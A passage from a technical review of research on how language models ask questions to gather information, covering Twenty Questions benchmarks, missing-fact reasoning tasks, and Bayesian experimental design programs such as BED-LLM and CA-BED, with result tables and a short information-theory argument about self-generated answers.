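The researchers first asked models how many facts were missing, without letting them ask for any. The models almost always answered that at least one was missing, but they underestimated how many. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models on average guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. The answer options included two lower and two higher numbers, so the choice of options doesn't explain the bias.

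Models also had trouble identifying which facts they needed. When they had to name all the missing facts at once, no model was right on more than 40% of problems with two missing facts or 20% with three. Telling them how many were missing helped only a little. The models usually answered correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so faulty logic was not the main obstacle.

In the full game, the researchers recorded separately whether a model's questions had produced enough information to settle the answer and whether its answer was right. The table shows the results for logic problems with three missing facts.

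| Model | Average questions | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 4.7 | 56.0% | 71.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 3.7 | 27.5% | 61.8% | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, asked fewer than three questions on average in problems that could require three. It gave the right answer more often than it had enough information to work it out, because it could guess. The statement about Alice is either true or false, so a model that had enough information in 40.5% of games and guessed at random in the rest would be right in about 70%. Counting only correct answers would make Gemini look much better at gathering information than it was.

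GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It almost always got enough information, but it usually kept asking. The test did not penalize extra questions, so asking too many was safer than asking too few. In medical diagnosis, where another question can mean another blood test, unnecessary questions might burden the patient.

The models stopped early even though their prompt included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient and an instruction not to guess. In a follow-up test, the researchers rejected any answer that came before the third question. The share of games in which Qwen3-30B Thinking got enough information rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, while GPT-5-mini barely improved. Part of the gain may come from the rejection itself, because it signals that more information is needed.

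A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, when only the second question was useful, the model ended the game with enough information nearly as often as when the first was useful, within five percentage points. When more facts were missing, the models that asked more questions tended to do better.

The medical problems follow published diagnostic procedures, in which one finding determines what to check next. GPT-5-mini did worse when it asked about the right things in the wrong order. In games where three findings were missing and it asked about all three, it recommended the right diagnosis or treatment 82% of the time when it followed the procedure's order and 62% of the time when it didn't. The order may not have caused the errors, because a model that misunderstands a case may both ask in the wrong order and draw the wrong conclusion.

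A model can also do well without asking anything. Given only the opening information from existing medical questions, Qwen3-30B Thinking picked the right answer 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the question set. In *Re-Search*, a game from November 2026, the questioner reads the problem that a research paper addresses and tries to work out the paper's solution by asking yes/no questions. It writes down its best guess before the first question and again after every ten, so the researchers can measure how good the guess was without any questions and how much the answers improved it.

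### Asking well and using the answers well

MT-InfoSeek also includes ordinary Twenty Questions, with no candidate list for the questioner. With GPT-5-mini as the answerer, the questioners found the following shares of targets:

| Questioner | 111 common animals, places, foods and objects | 200 general objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 38% |
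| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 23% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 11% |

These scores depend on the answerer. When a Qwen3-30B model answered instead, GPT-5 found 40% of the common targets and fell behind Gemini 3 Flash, which found 46%. But wrong answers don't explain most of the failures. In an audit of questions with a clear answer, GPT-5-mini answered incorrectly 0.1% of the time, while the questioners failed in 72% of the audited games.

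A questioner can fail because its questions yield too little information or because it doesn't use the information it gets. To tell these apart, Huang and colleagues replayed each finished game with a list of candidates that the questioner had never seen. They divided each question's expected information gain by the entropy that remained, which gives the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question was expected to remove. In a check on this measure, a person compared pairs of questions and preferred the higher-scoring one in 76.5% of cases.

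Models that asked better questions generally found more targets, but there were exceptions. GPT-5-mini's questions about the common targets removed 20% of the remaining uncertainty on average, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash, yet Gemini found more targets. On the general objects, with the Qwen answerer, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash asked almost equally informative questions, but Qwen3-4B found 21% of the targets and Gemini found 30%.

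The researchers then gave the same finished dialogues to different models and asked each to name the target. Because the questions and answers were identical, any difference in results had to come from how well the models used them. The stronger models found the target more often. Some of the original questioners had therefore gathered useful information but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

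In the replays, early questions removed large groups, such as everything that isn't alive, but the entropy fell much more slowly once only a few similar candidates remained. It is hard to find a clear question that separates similar things. The smaller number of candidates doesn't explain the slowdown, because an even split gains one bit whether it divides 400 candidates or four. Later questions were also more likely to be ambiguous for the remaining candidates, so the answerer would have had to pass. The stronger models could still get some information from a pass, while weaker ones often stopped making progress.

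Huang and colleagues examined several games that Qwen3-4B lost. In one, the answers pointed to a bear or something like it, but the model returned to candidates that the answers had already excluded. In another, it kept asking about an object's materials and chemistry when it should have asked about its use, and ended with a nonsensical guess.

### Repetitive questions

Hutson and colleagues studied questioning habits in *GuessingGame*, published in September 2025. A model had 50 turns to identify one of 858 everyday objects, again without a list of them. It played one game per object in every setting. Unlike in Twenty Questions, it could ask open questions such as "What is it made of?" as well as yes/no questions.

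Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, found 39.4% of the objects under these rules and 32.1% when it could ask only yes/no questions. Even when it could ask other kinds of questions, 94% of its questions were yes/no questions. About a fifth of its questions were direct guesses at the object.

The researchers often saw the model ask a series of nearly identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. They call this enumerative questioning. It resembles the way young children guess individual items.

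The researchers greatly reduced the problem by prohibiting the model from asking the same type of question twice in a row. The five types were physical attributes, function, location, category and direct guesses. The model's success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%, and its successful games took an average of 12.6 questions instead of 23.3. The model evidently had enough knowledge to ask better questions but didn't do so by default.

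When the researchers required open-ended questions until the final guess, the success rate rose to 97.4%. This result doesn't carry over to yes/no games, because an answer like "shiny metal" can convey much more than one bit.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found 64.1% of the objects without any special rules, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found 74.1%. Two of the study's authors found 96.3% in 80 games, and two volunteers new to the task found 88.8% in another 80. People also needed far fewer questions. The volunteers averaged nine when they succeeded, compared with 16.5 for Gemini and 20 for GPT-4o.

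Hutson and colleagues also examined whether more informative questions lead to shorter games. Because there was no candidate list, they tracked a belief about the target's properties, such as "metal" or "found in kitchens". After each answer, another language model listed the properties that the answer supported or contradicted and scored each one. A program used the scores to update the belief and measured the information gained as the size of the change. An increase of one standard deviation in information gained was associated with games 43% shorter.

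This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the measure. The belief starts out empty, so the first answers can change it more than later ones. A short game consists mostly of early answers, which could raise its average gain even if its questions were no better. A second measure, which removed objects from an existing database of common knowledge, showed a weaker link. With that measure, the same increase went with 19% shorter games.

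### Models from 2026

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) tested six newer models in September 2026. The questioner saw the opening paragraphs of n Wikipedia articles, with n ranging from 4 to 1,024, and had only log₂ n questions to find the target, or ten questions for 1,024 articles. It could see all the articles and the earlier answers at every turn, but had to work out for itself which candidates remained. A second copy of the same model answered, seeing only the target article and the question.

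Each model played 68 games. Claude Opus 5 won 28, and the other five (Kimi K3, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each won between 45 and 56. The combined results for these five fit a formula in which each round succeeds with probability 0.928, so the predicted success rate is 0.928², or 86%, with four articles and 0.928¹⁰, or 47%, with 1,024. Each model played at most eight games with each number of articles, so small differences between models mean little.

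With no spare questions, every uneven split leads to some lost games. The share of opening questions that received a yes ranged from 49% for the two most balanced models to 22% for the least balanced. If 22% of 1,024 articles are on the yes side, a no leaves about 800, and nine more questions can tell apart only 512. The imbalance was just as large with eight articles as with 1,024, so the length of the text did not cause it. Potash suggests that the models habitually ask narrow questions.

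Only two models gained a full bit per question on average. They were also the only ones that sometimes split the articles by title, for instance by first letter. They did this in about a quarter of their questions when there were 32 or more articles. The prompt neither suggested nor prohibited this.

Potash had three language models judge where the lost games went wrong. Roughly half of the losses came from a wrong answer to a question, and most of the others came from questions that never separated the target from the article the model named. Claude Opus 5 lost mainly because of wrong answers, so its low score is a poor measure of its questions. The other five models lost more often because their questions failed to separate the two articles.

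A model named an article that its own answers had ruled out in only 2% to 4% of losses. In MT-InfoSeek's Twenty Questions games, by contrast, models often failed to use what they had learned. Potash's models were newer, but they could also see every candidate, which makes it much easier to check a final guess against the answers.

In early trials, questioners also sometimes asked whether the subject was one thing "rather than" another, because they were considering a rival article. Without access to that article, the answerer had no context for the comparison and tended to say no. Before the main test, Potash changed the instructions to prohibit such comparisons.

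The amount of reasoning the models wrote varied by a factor of 4.5 but had little relation to how often they won. In Pedrozo's study, though, switching reasoning on made a great difference to a small model, so whether a model writes out any reasoning may matter more than how much it writes.

Smaller models from 2026 still vary widely in how often they find the target. In *CA-BED* (June 2026), GPT-5.4-nano found 28.8% of targets in Twenty Questions when prompted directly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 61.3%. With a program that scored their questions and updated the probability of each candidate, both found more than 80%.

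A simple program also did better than every language model in the main comparison of *AFFORDANCE20Q* (June 2026), which tests whether models can reason from the physical properties of objects to their possible uses. The program chose each question to reduce entropy as much as possible, and succeeded in 51.2% of games, after 4.6 questions on average. When it failed, it had often settled on the wrong candidate.

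## Choosing questions by scoring a model's own candidate list

Most of the programs that beat direct prompting started from a list of candidates that the researchers supplied. A doctor or a player of Twenty Questions rarely has such a list. BED-LLM, a program that Choudhury and colleagues built, has the language model write the list and revises it after every answer. It treats each question as an experiment and is named after Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing experiments by how much their results should reduce uncertainty.

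### One turn of BED-LLM

The program repeats these steps until it finds the target or runs out of questions:

1. It prompts the model for a varied list of candidates that fit every answer so far.
2. For each candidate and each earlier question, it obtains the model's probability of the answer that the answerer actually gave. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, it discards the candidate. This is a consistency filter with some tolerance for doubt.
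3. It removes duplicates, adds the candidates that survived from the previous turn, and gives everything on the list the same probability. If the list has fewer than 15 candidates, it prompts for more, up to three times in all.
4. The model reads the conversation and the list, and writes 15 questions that should split the list roughly evenly.
5. For every question and every candidate, the program obtains the model's probability of each possible answer.
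6. It uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain, with the formula that allows for unreliable answers, and asks the question with the highest gain.
7. It adds the question and the answer to the conversation.

If only one candidate is left, or if a direct guess has the highest gain, the program guesses the candidate with a question such as "Is it a horse?" A wrong guess uses up one of the twenty questions.

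To make the list more varied, the prompt for the first step tells the model to look for features that the answers leave open and to vary the candidates along them. The program also raises the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. It puts the most recent question at the top of the conversation so that the candidates are less likely to violate the newest restriction.

In the fifth step, the prompt contains only the question and the candidate, not the conversation, because earlier questions don't affect facts such as whether an otter swims. When Choudhury and colleagues included the conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 14 percentage points.

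### A scoring round

Suppose the target is an animal, and the answerer has said yes to "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it heavier than a grown man?" The model lists a horse, a giraffe, an elephant, a polar bear, an orca and a crocodile. For the crocodile, it gives a probability of 0.01 to a yes on the mammal question, so the program discards the crocodile. The other five animals each get a probability of 0.2.

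The table shows four questions the model might propose, with invented probabilities that the answer is yes for each animal. The last three columns are in bits.

| Question | Horse | Giraffe | Elephant | Polar bear | Orca | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy once the target is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it eat meat? | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.972 | 0.081 | 0.89 |
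| Is it the horse? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Is it dangerous to people? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.21 |
| Does it have lungs? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

The program asks whether the animal eats meat. A program that scored questions only by the entropy of the predicted answer would ask whether it is dangerous. A program that sorted every animal into yes or no would split the animals two against three on both questions, so it could not choose between the questions.

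Suppose the answer is yes. The filter removes the horse, the giraffe and the elephant, which leaves the polar bear and the orca. The program then prompts the model for more animals that fit all three answers. Suppose the model adds a lion, a tiger, a walrus and a leopard seal, and all four pass the filter. The list then has six animals, each with a probability of one in six.

Resetting the probabilities discards some information. If the program had asked whether the animal was dangerous and received a yes, all five animals would have passed the filter, because the lowest probability of a yes is 0.30. Their probabilities would have stayed equal, although Bayes' rule would have made the polar bear about three times as likely as the horse. The expected gain of 0.21 bits was calculated for an update by Bayes' rule, which BED-LLM only approximates. Choudhury and colleagues accept this because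 they think full Bayesian updating takes too much computation.

A short list of candidates may be enough to rank the questions. In one game about celebrities, the researchers scored the same five questions with lists of different lengths, and the ranking was the same with 10 candidates as with 85. But the same model generated all the candidates, so a longer list may have the same gaps as a short one.

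### Candidate first or answer first

To score a question, the program needs a joint probability for each combination of candidate and answer, such as the probability that the target is an orca and the answer is yes. It can get this from a language model by estimating the probability of either the candidate or the answer first, then the probability of the other given that one.

Suppose the horse and the orca are the only candidates, and the program is scoring the question "Does it live in the sea?" (These numbers are invented too.) In the candidate-first order, the program gives each animal a probability of 0.5, then gets the model's probability of a yes for each. If that is 1 for the orca and 0 for the horse, the probability that the animal is the orca and the answer is yes is 0.5.

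In the answer-first order, the program asks the model how likely a yes is, without naming an animal. Suppose the model gives 0.3. The program then adds a yes to the conversation and asks what the animal is. If the model answers "orca" with probability 0.8, the same combination of a yes and "orca" has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The rules of probability require both orders to give the same result, but a language model computes the numbers from different prompts, so they may not agree. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this kind of consistency by asking three models for the probabilities of related future events. They checked whether the numbers broke basic rules, for example by adding up to more than 1. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When the related questions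 shared one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of thirty.

Another drawback of the answer-first order is that the belief about the target can depend on a question that hasn't been asked yet. In the example, this order gives the orca an overall probability of 0.24. If the program were considering "Does it have hooves?" instead, the model might give "no" a probability of 0.4 and then answer "orca" with probability 0.9, for an overall probability of 0.36.

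Choudhury and colleagues chose the candidate-first order mainly because it requires reliable probabilities only for the answers yes and no. In either order, the program needs only a sample of the part that comes first, and language models are good at producing plausible examples. For the part that comes second, it needs reliable probabilities to calculate an entropy. In the answer-first order, these probabilities cover every name the model might produce, including rare ones, and models tend to put far too much probability on a few names. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, a talk by one of BED-LLM's developers, also says that the program doesn't need good estimates of uncertainty about the candidates if it can get good ones about the answers.

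The preference could reverse in other tasks. If the only candidates are "the theory is true" and "the theory is false", and the answers are long passages of text, the probabilities of the candidates are easier to estimate than those of the answers.

### Results with the target list withheld

The researchers tested BED-LLM on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 "things", including clothing, professions and mythical creatures. The questioner knew the category but never saw the list of targets. Six models from 2024 each played every target, and in the main tests a separate copy of the same model answered the questions. After each question, the program recorded the questioner's best guess without telling the answerer. A game counted as a success if the guess after the twentieth question matched the target's name, so the final guess did not use up a question.

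The table compares BED-LLM with direct prompting and with versions that each change part of the method. The last column is the average over all six models and three sets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | GPT-4o, celebrities | GPT-4o, things | Average of all 18 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% | 30% |
| Direct prompting with written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% | 40% |
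| Scoring without the filter | 25% | 52% | 19% | 27% |
| The model picks from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% | 39% |
| Scoring in the answer-first order | 70% | 55% | 26% | 42% |
| Most even split, with each candidate sorted into yes or no | 83% | 63% | 40% | 55% |
| Highest entropy of the predicted answer | 88% | 64% | 49% | 58% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% | 71% |

BED-LLM had the highest success rate with every model on every set. Its rates ranged from 26%, for the small Llama 3.1 8B on things, to 95%, for Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B on animals. Direct prompting ranged from 8% to 45%, and BED-LLM more than doubled its rate in ten of the 18 comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so a small gap within a column may be due to chance. The order of the averages is more reliable because it is based on 1,800 games per method.

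The filter made the biggest difference. Without it, the program still wrote a list and calculated expected gains, but it did slightly worse on average than a model that simply asked its next question. The effect varied a great deal. Without the filter, GPT-4o fell from 93% to 25% on animals but only from 86% to 52% on celebrities.

Calculating the scores also mattered. When the model received the same kind of filtered list and proposed questions but had to pick the most informative one itself, average success was 39%. Cui and colleagues had also found little benefit in letting a model pick from several questions without a calculation.

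Like most earlier programs, the even-split version simplifies by treating the answer as certain once the target is known. Scoring questions only by the entropy of the predicted answer, but with the model's actual probabilities, added two or three points on average. Subtracting the entropy that remains once the target is known added another 13. This last gain was largest for celebrities, at about 20 points, perhaps because many questions about people, such as whether someone is an artist, have no clear answer even when you know who the person is.

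Choudhury and colleagues also let Qwen 2.5 72B ask up to fifty questions. BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout, though its lead narrowed as the other methods found the easier targets.

### Lists that are too narrow

In one test, the researchers asked a model 200 times for a random famous person known for contributions to the arts but not to science, and told it to avoid the most famous figures. Rainforth reports only six names across the 200 replies: Vincent van Gogh (93 times), Salvador Dalí (44), Frida Kahlo (37), Georgia O'Keeffe (10), August Wilson (8) and Auguste Rodin (8). The entropy of the replies is 2.0 bits, the same as for four equally likely people, although thousands of famous artists, writers and musicians fit the description.

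Asking for a whole list at once reduces the problem, because the model can see the names it has already written. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared separate requests with two alternatives: asking for all the items in one reply, and asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. Both alternatives gave more varied responses than separate requests did, with similar quality.

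Even a long list can be incomplete. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of valid answers to simple questions that a model produces as its list grows. GPT-4o covered 48% with up to ten answers, 67% with up to twenty and 90% with up to fifty. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 increased coverage only from 93% to 94%, so the model would probably never have listed some valid answers. *HypoSpace* (2025) found similar diminishing returns when models repeatedly proposed explanations for a set of observations.

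BED-LLM's list of 15 therefore leaves out most of the possibilities early in a game. The omissions are harmless if the list is a fair sample of the possibilities, just as an opinion poll can be accurate without surveying everyone. A list of favourites isn't a fair sample, and its omissions can distort the scores.

Suppose the model begins a game about animals by listing a lion, a tiger, a cheetah, an elephant, a horse and a dolphin. The table compares the gain of two questions on this invented list with their gain on the 100 animals that Choudhury and colleagues used as targets.

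| Question | Yes and no on the model's list | Gain on the list in bits | Yes and no among the 100 targets | Gain on the targets in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it belong to the cat family? | 3 and 3 | 1 | 6 and 94 | 0.33 |
| Is it a mammal? | 6 and 0 | 0 | 58 and 42 | 0.98 |

The program would ask about cats and would give the mammal question no value, although the mammal question gains three times as much as the cat question on the real targets. After a no, the list would shrink to three animals while 94 targets remained possible. Kriz and colleagues point out the same problem in a list of only mammals, which gives "Is it a mammal?" a score of almost zero.

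Showing the model the list can make this worse, because the model then writes questions to divide those particular candidates. Choudhury and colleagues, who acknowledge this risk, found that showing the list worked well in Twenty Questions but less well when the candidates were vague and overlapping.

### Candidates that contradict the answers

When language models list candidates, they often include some that the conversation has already ruled out. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had received yes answers to "Is the person male?" and to a question about civil rights or social justice. Its list of 15 people still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and the filter removed both.

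Choudhury and colleagues report that such mistakes become more common as the conversation gets longer. They suggest that a good series of questions may be part of the cause, because each answer concerns a different property and the model has to satisfy all of them together. Checking one candidate against one answer is much simpler, so a model can catch mistakes in its own list, but only if it knows the relevant facts.

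A higher filter threshold removes more impossible candidates, but it is also more likely to remove the target after an unusual or mistaken answer. At 0.2, the filter removes the target if the model gives any answer in the conversation less than a one-in-five chance. Listing the target again later doesn't help, because the program checks every new candidate against the whole conversation and will reject it again.

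### A missing target

After the filter removes Davis and Parks, eleven Americans and two South Africans, Desmond Tutu and Nelson Mandela, remain on the list. Mahatma Gandhi fits both answers but isn't on it. If the target is Gandhi and the program asks whether the person was American, the answer is no, and only Tutu and Mandela are left. If it then asks whether the person was a clergyman, the answer is again no, and only Mandela is left. The program will guess the wrong person even though its questions were sensible and the answers were true.

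Further questions alone can't fix this, because a candidate outside the list has a probability of zero, as Filbry and colleagues note, and no answer can raise it. The target can return only if the program adds candidates to the list. Adding candidates departs from strict Bayesian updating, but an open-ended game requires it.

BED-LLM generates new candidates at every turn, guided by the answers so far. After a no to "American", for example, a prompt for more names may well produce Gandhi. The target doesn't need to be on the first list, provided that it appears before the questions run out and that the earlier questions happened to separate it from other possibilities. An obscure target may never appear. This may partly explain why BED-LLM's average success was about 86% for animals and 74% for celebrities but only 52% for things, a category with no clear limits.

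It seems safer for the program to refill the list automatically than to let the model decide when. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) gave language models a record of how often their current set of explanations had failed, and the record had almost no effect on whether they looked for new ones. But when the prompt stated the expected gain from expanding the set, every model became more likely to expand it as the gain rose.

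### Computing cost

With 15 questions and 15 candidates, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of answer probabilities for each question it asks, or up to 4,500 in a full game, as well as those for the filter. The researchers timed each method on all 100 animals with Qwen 2.5 72B:

| Method | Time for 100 games |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 26 minutes |
| Direct prompting with written reasoning | 35 minutes |
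| The model picks from the proposed questions | 45 minutes |
| BED-LLM | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| Most even split | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| Highest entropy of the predicted answer | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| Scoring without the filter | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| Scoring in the answer-first order | 41 hours 14 minutes |

BED-LLM took five to six times as long as direct prompting, or about a minute and a half per game. Using the full formula takes no longer than scoring the predicted answer's entropy, because both use the same probabilities. The version without the filter was slower because its games took more questions. The answer-first order was by far the slowest, because the program has to calculate probabilities for whole names under every possible answer to every question.

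The time per game varies greatly with the model and the equipment. When Kriz and colleagues ran BED-LLM with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model from 2026, a game took almost 40 minutes. The same model took 39 seconds per game after they trained it to ask informative questions directly.

### Film preferences

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on learning a person's taste in films, a task without a simple target. They took the ratings of 200 real users from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a one-paragraph profile of each user's taste. The answerer then played a user with that profile.

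The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above", so an answer could carry up to 2.3 bits. Each candidate was a paragraph-long profile of the user. In Rainforth's example, the imagined user likes fast-paced thrillers, witty dialogue and clever plot twists, and dislikes predictable plots and a lack of originality. Many other profiles would fit the same person, so the program can't narrow the list to one right answer. Each turn, it used at least five candidate profiles and eight candidate questions, and the model wrote the questions without being shown the profiles.

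After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answerer rated them from 1 to 5 according to the hidden profile. BED-LLM's recommendations averaged higher ratings than those from direct prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the answerer were different models. The margin was smaller than in Twenty Questions because direct prompting already did fairly well.

Choosing questions only by the entropy of the predicted answer gave no improvement over direct prompting. In the researchers' example, a question about ice cream would score well, although the answer has nothing to do with a person's taste in films. Such questions are probably more common when the target is vague, which makes the second half of the formula more important.

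The experiment measured how well the films matched a written summary, as judged by the same model that had answered the questions. Real users might answer less consistently, and might not like a film just because it fits a description of their taste.

### Planning over a tree of conversations

BED-LLM follows the one-step rule, so it can miss a question that is useful for the follow-ups it makes possible. *CA-BED*, short for conversation-aware Bayesian experimental design, plans ahead by building a tree of possible questions and answers, as Uncertainty of Thoughts does. In the experiments, the model wrote three questions at each point in the tree, and the tree was two questions deep.

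At the end of each path, the program calculates how far the entropy has fallen. It scores an opening question by averaging these results over the possible answers, counting only the best follow-up to each answer. Uncertainty of Thoughts instead counts all the follow-ups equally.

CA-BED also handles answers more cautiously. The model states the probability of each answer for each candidate as a number in its reply. The program then moves these numbers partway towards a constant, so that no answer reduces a candidate's probability to zero. It updates the candidates' probabilities with Bayes' rule and stops when one exceeds 0.8 or the questions run out.

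In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025, both asked and answered the questions. The targets were 111 common items in Twenty Questions and the murderers in 100 detective stories with five suspects each.

| Method | Success in Twenty Questions | Success in detective stories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with cautious updates | 90.1% | 33.0% |
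| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

The third row shows that cautious updating accounts for much of the improvement in Twenty Questions. The original Uncertainty of Thoughts, which uses a strict consistency filter, finished after 7.2 questions on average but had often ruled out the target by then. With cautious updates it took 12.8 questions, the same as CA-BED, and found the target 30 percentage points more often. The cautious version still sorted every candidate into a yes group or a no group, which may matter more in the detective stories, where a suspect's reply is rarely conclusive. With GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as questioners, CA-BED beat the cautious version in Twenty Questions by four and seven points respectively.

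Every program in these comparisons looked two questions ahead, so the comparisons don't measure the value of planning. The comparison with direct prompting is also uneven, because CA-BED works from a fixed list that always includes the target, while the directly prompted model receives the conversation.

The researchers also had a stronger model read the finished conversations and name the target. In Twenty Questions, it was right for 95% of the directly prompted conversations and 86% of CA-BED's. Directly prompted conversations often include explicit guesses, which can make the target obvious to a later reader. Even so, the result suggests that many of the directly prompted games failed because the questioner drew the wrong conclusion, not because it had asked too little.

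Multiple-choice questions shortened the average game of Twenty Questions from 12.8 questions to 8.8, but they reduced success in the detective stories, apparently because the model couldn't write clearly distinct answer options.

Planning takes a lot of computation because every question in the tree requires the probability of an answer for each candidate. CA-BED saves and reuses these probabilities, which works because each one depends only on the question and the candidate. *CA-BED* mentions that a model could generate or revise the candidate list during the conversation but doesn't test this, so a target missing from the list remains a problem.

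### Models that update their own beliefs

BED-LLM's filter and equal probabilities make up for the model's poor use of earlier answers. Newer models that write out their reasoning may need them less. Filbry and colleagues adapted BED-LLM's version of Twenty Questions to test how well models update probabilities themselves. At each turn, a model judged how well every animal on its list fitted the whole conversation. The researchers compared the resulting belief with the one Bayes' rule gives using the model's own answer probabilities.

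Without written reasoning, all five models' probabilities soon deviated from Bayes' rule. By the end of the game, they gave the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that followed the rule and chose its questions accordingly. Written reasoning greatly reduced the gap for the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with the rule for up to ten questions.

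A second task, about fictional proteins, had known probabilities, so the researchers could check the results against the correct values. In one example, Gemma 4 31B gave the likeliest protein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning and the correct 0.967 with reasoning. It then typically kept checking its arithmetic for thousands of tokens, which would add computation if it had to update its belief after every question.

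Filbry and colleagues conclude that programs like BED-LLM "may no longer be necessary" for reasoning models. Their result is more about how a model updates its beliefs than about whether it needs a list of candidates. In their version of Twenty Questions, the program still kept an explicit list of animals, which it filtered and extended at every turn, and they recommend keeping a written record of the model's beliefs. The comparison also measured whether a model was consistent with its own answer probabilities, and those probabilities can be wrong about the animals.

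Kriz and colleagues found less benefit from BED-LLM than its developers had. With Gemma 4 E4B, it did only modestly better than the same model with written reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. They suggest that the model's own probabilities were too poor to guide the search. BED-LLM had raised Llama 3.1 8B from 8% to 63% on animals, so small model size alone can't explain the weaker results.

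## When the model supplies the answers

BED-LLM scores questions by predicting how someone would answer them, and in most tests of such programs a model has also given the actual answers. These are different jobs. Suppose a user is thinking of an otter and the question is "Does it live in water?" A model can supply an answer in three situations:

- It knows that the target is the otter and answers on the user's behalf.
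- It doesn't know the target, but it has the otter on its list and predicts what the user would say if the otter were the target.
- It doesn't know the target and writes a yes or no itself, as if the user had replied.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine that the user had picked the horse instead. A model that has access to the target would change its answer, but a model that answers its own question would not, because its input is the same. The prediction about otters would also stay the same, but it is not a claim about what the user picked.

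### The limit on self-generated answers

Suppose the user secretly picks one of the eight animals from the first table, each with equal probability. The model asks the table's three questions and answers them itself with yes, yes and no. Its list shrinks from eight animals to four, two and one, and it names the otter. The user's choice had no effect on the answers, so the probability that the user picked the otter is still one in eight. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much, because a program that assumed a 10% error rate for each answer would give the otter a probability of 0.9³, or 73%.

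A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers every case of this kind. Let T be the target, S the model's trained weights and prompt, and A the answers it generates. The model computes A from S and some random numbers used for sampling, and those numbers are independent of T.

The mutual information I(T; S) is the average fall in the entropy of T from learning S. A question's expected information gain is also a mutual information, between the target and the answer. We can work out what S and A together reveal about T by taking them in either order:

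I(T; S and A) = I(T; S) + I(T; A, once S is known)

I(T; S and A) = I(T; A) + I(T; S, once A is known)

The last term in the first line is zero, because A adds only random numbers to S. The last term in the second line can't be negative. Therefore

I(T; A) ≤ I(T; S)

However many answers the model generates, they can't contain more information about the target than the model's weights and prompt do. In the example, S contains no information about the user's choice, so the answers don't either. Raising the sampling temperature or taking a vote among many samples changes A but doesn't raise this limit.

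The general formula for expected information gain gives the same result if the answer model is right. When the language model answers its own question, a yes is equally likely whatever the target is, as with the question "Is it lucky?", so the gain is zero. The list shrinks only because the program uses an answer model meant for someone who knows the target.

Treating invented answers as evidence can also make a good judgement worse. Suppose a patient has either flu or a cold, and the model correctly gives flu a probability of 0.7 from what the patient has said. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of cold patients have a fever, and nobody has taken this patient's temperature. The probability that the patient has a fever is then 0.66.

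If the model draws an answer at random with that probability and updates on it, its probability for flu rises to 0.95 after a yes or falls to 0.21 after a no. The average is still 0.7, so the model has gained no information. But it will diagnose a cold in 34% of such cases and be right 56% of the time overall, compared with 70% if it ignored the invented answer and always diagnosed flu. If it instead always assumes the more likely answer, a fever, it will still be right 70% of the time but will report 95% confidence.

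The figure of 0.66 is useful as long as it is treated as a prediction. A program needs it to decide whether to take the patient's temperature. Programs that plan ahead, such as Uncertainty of Thoughts, also simulate both answers to a question, but they discard candidates only after receiving a real reply.

### What self-questioning can bring out

The best reply to this argument is that a model's first answer may use only part of the information in its weights and prompt. The theorem limits what they contain, but it doesn't guarantee that one direct question will extract all of it.

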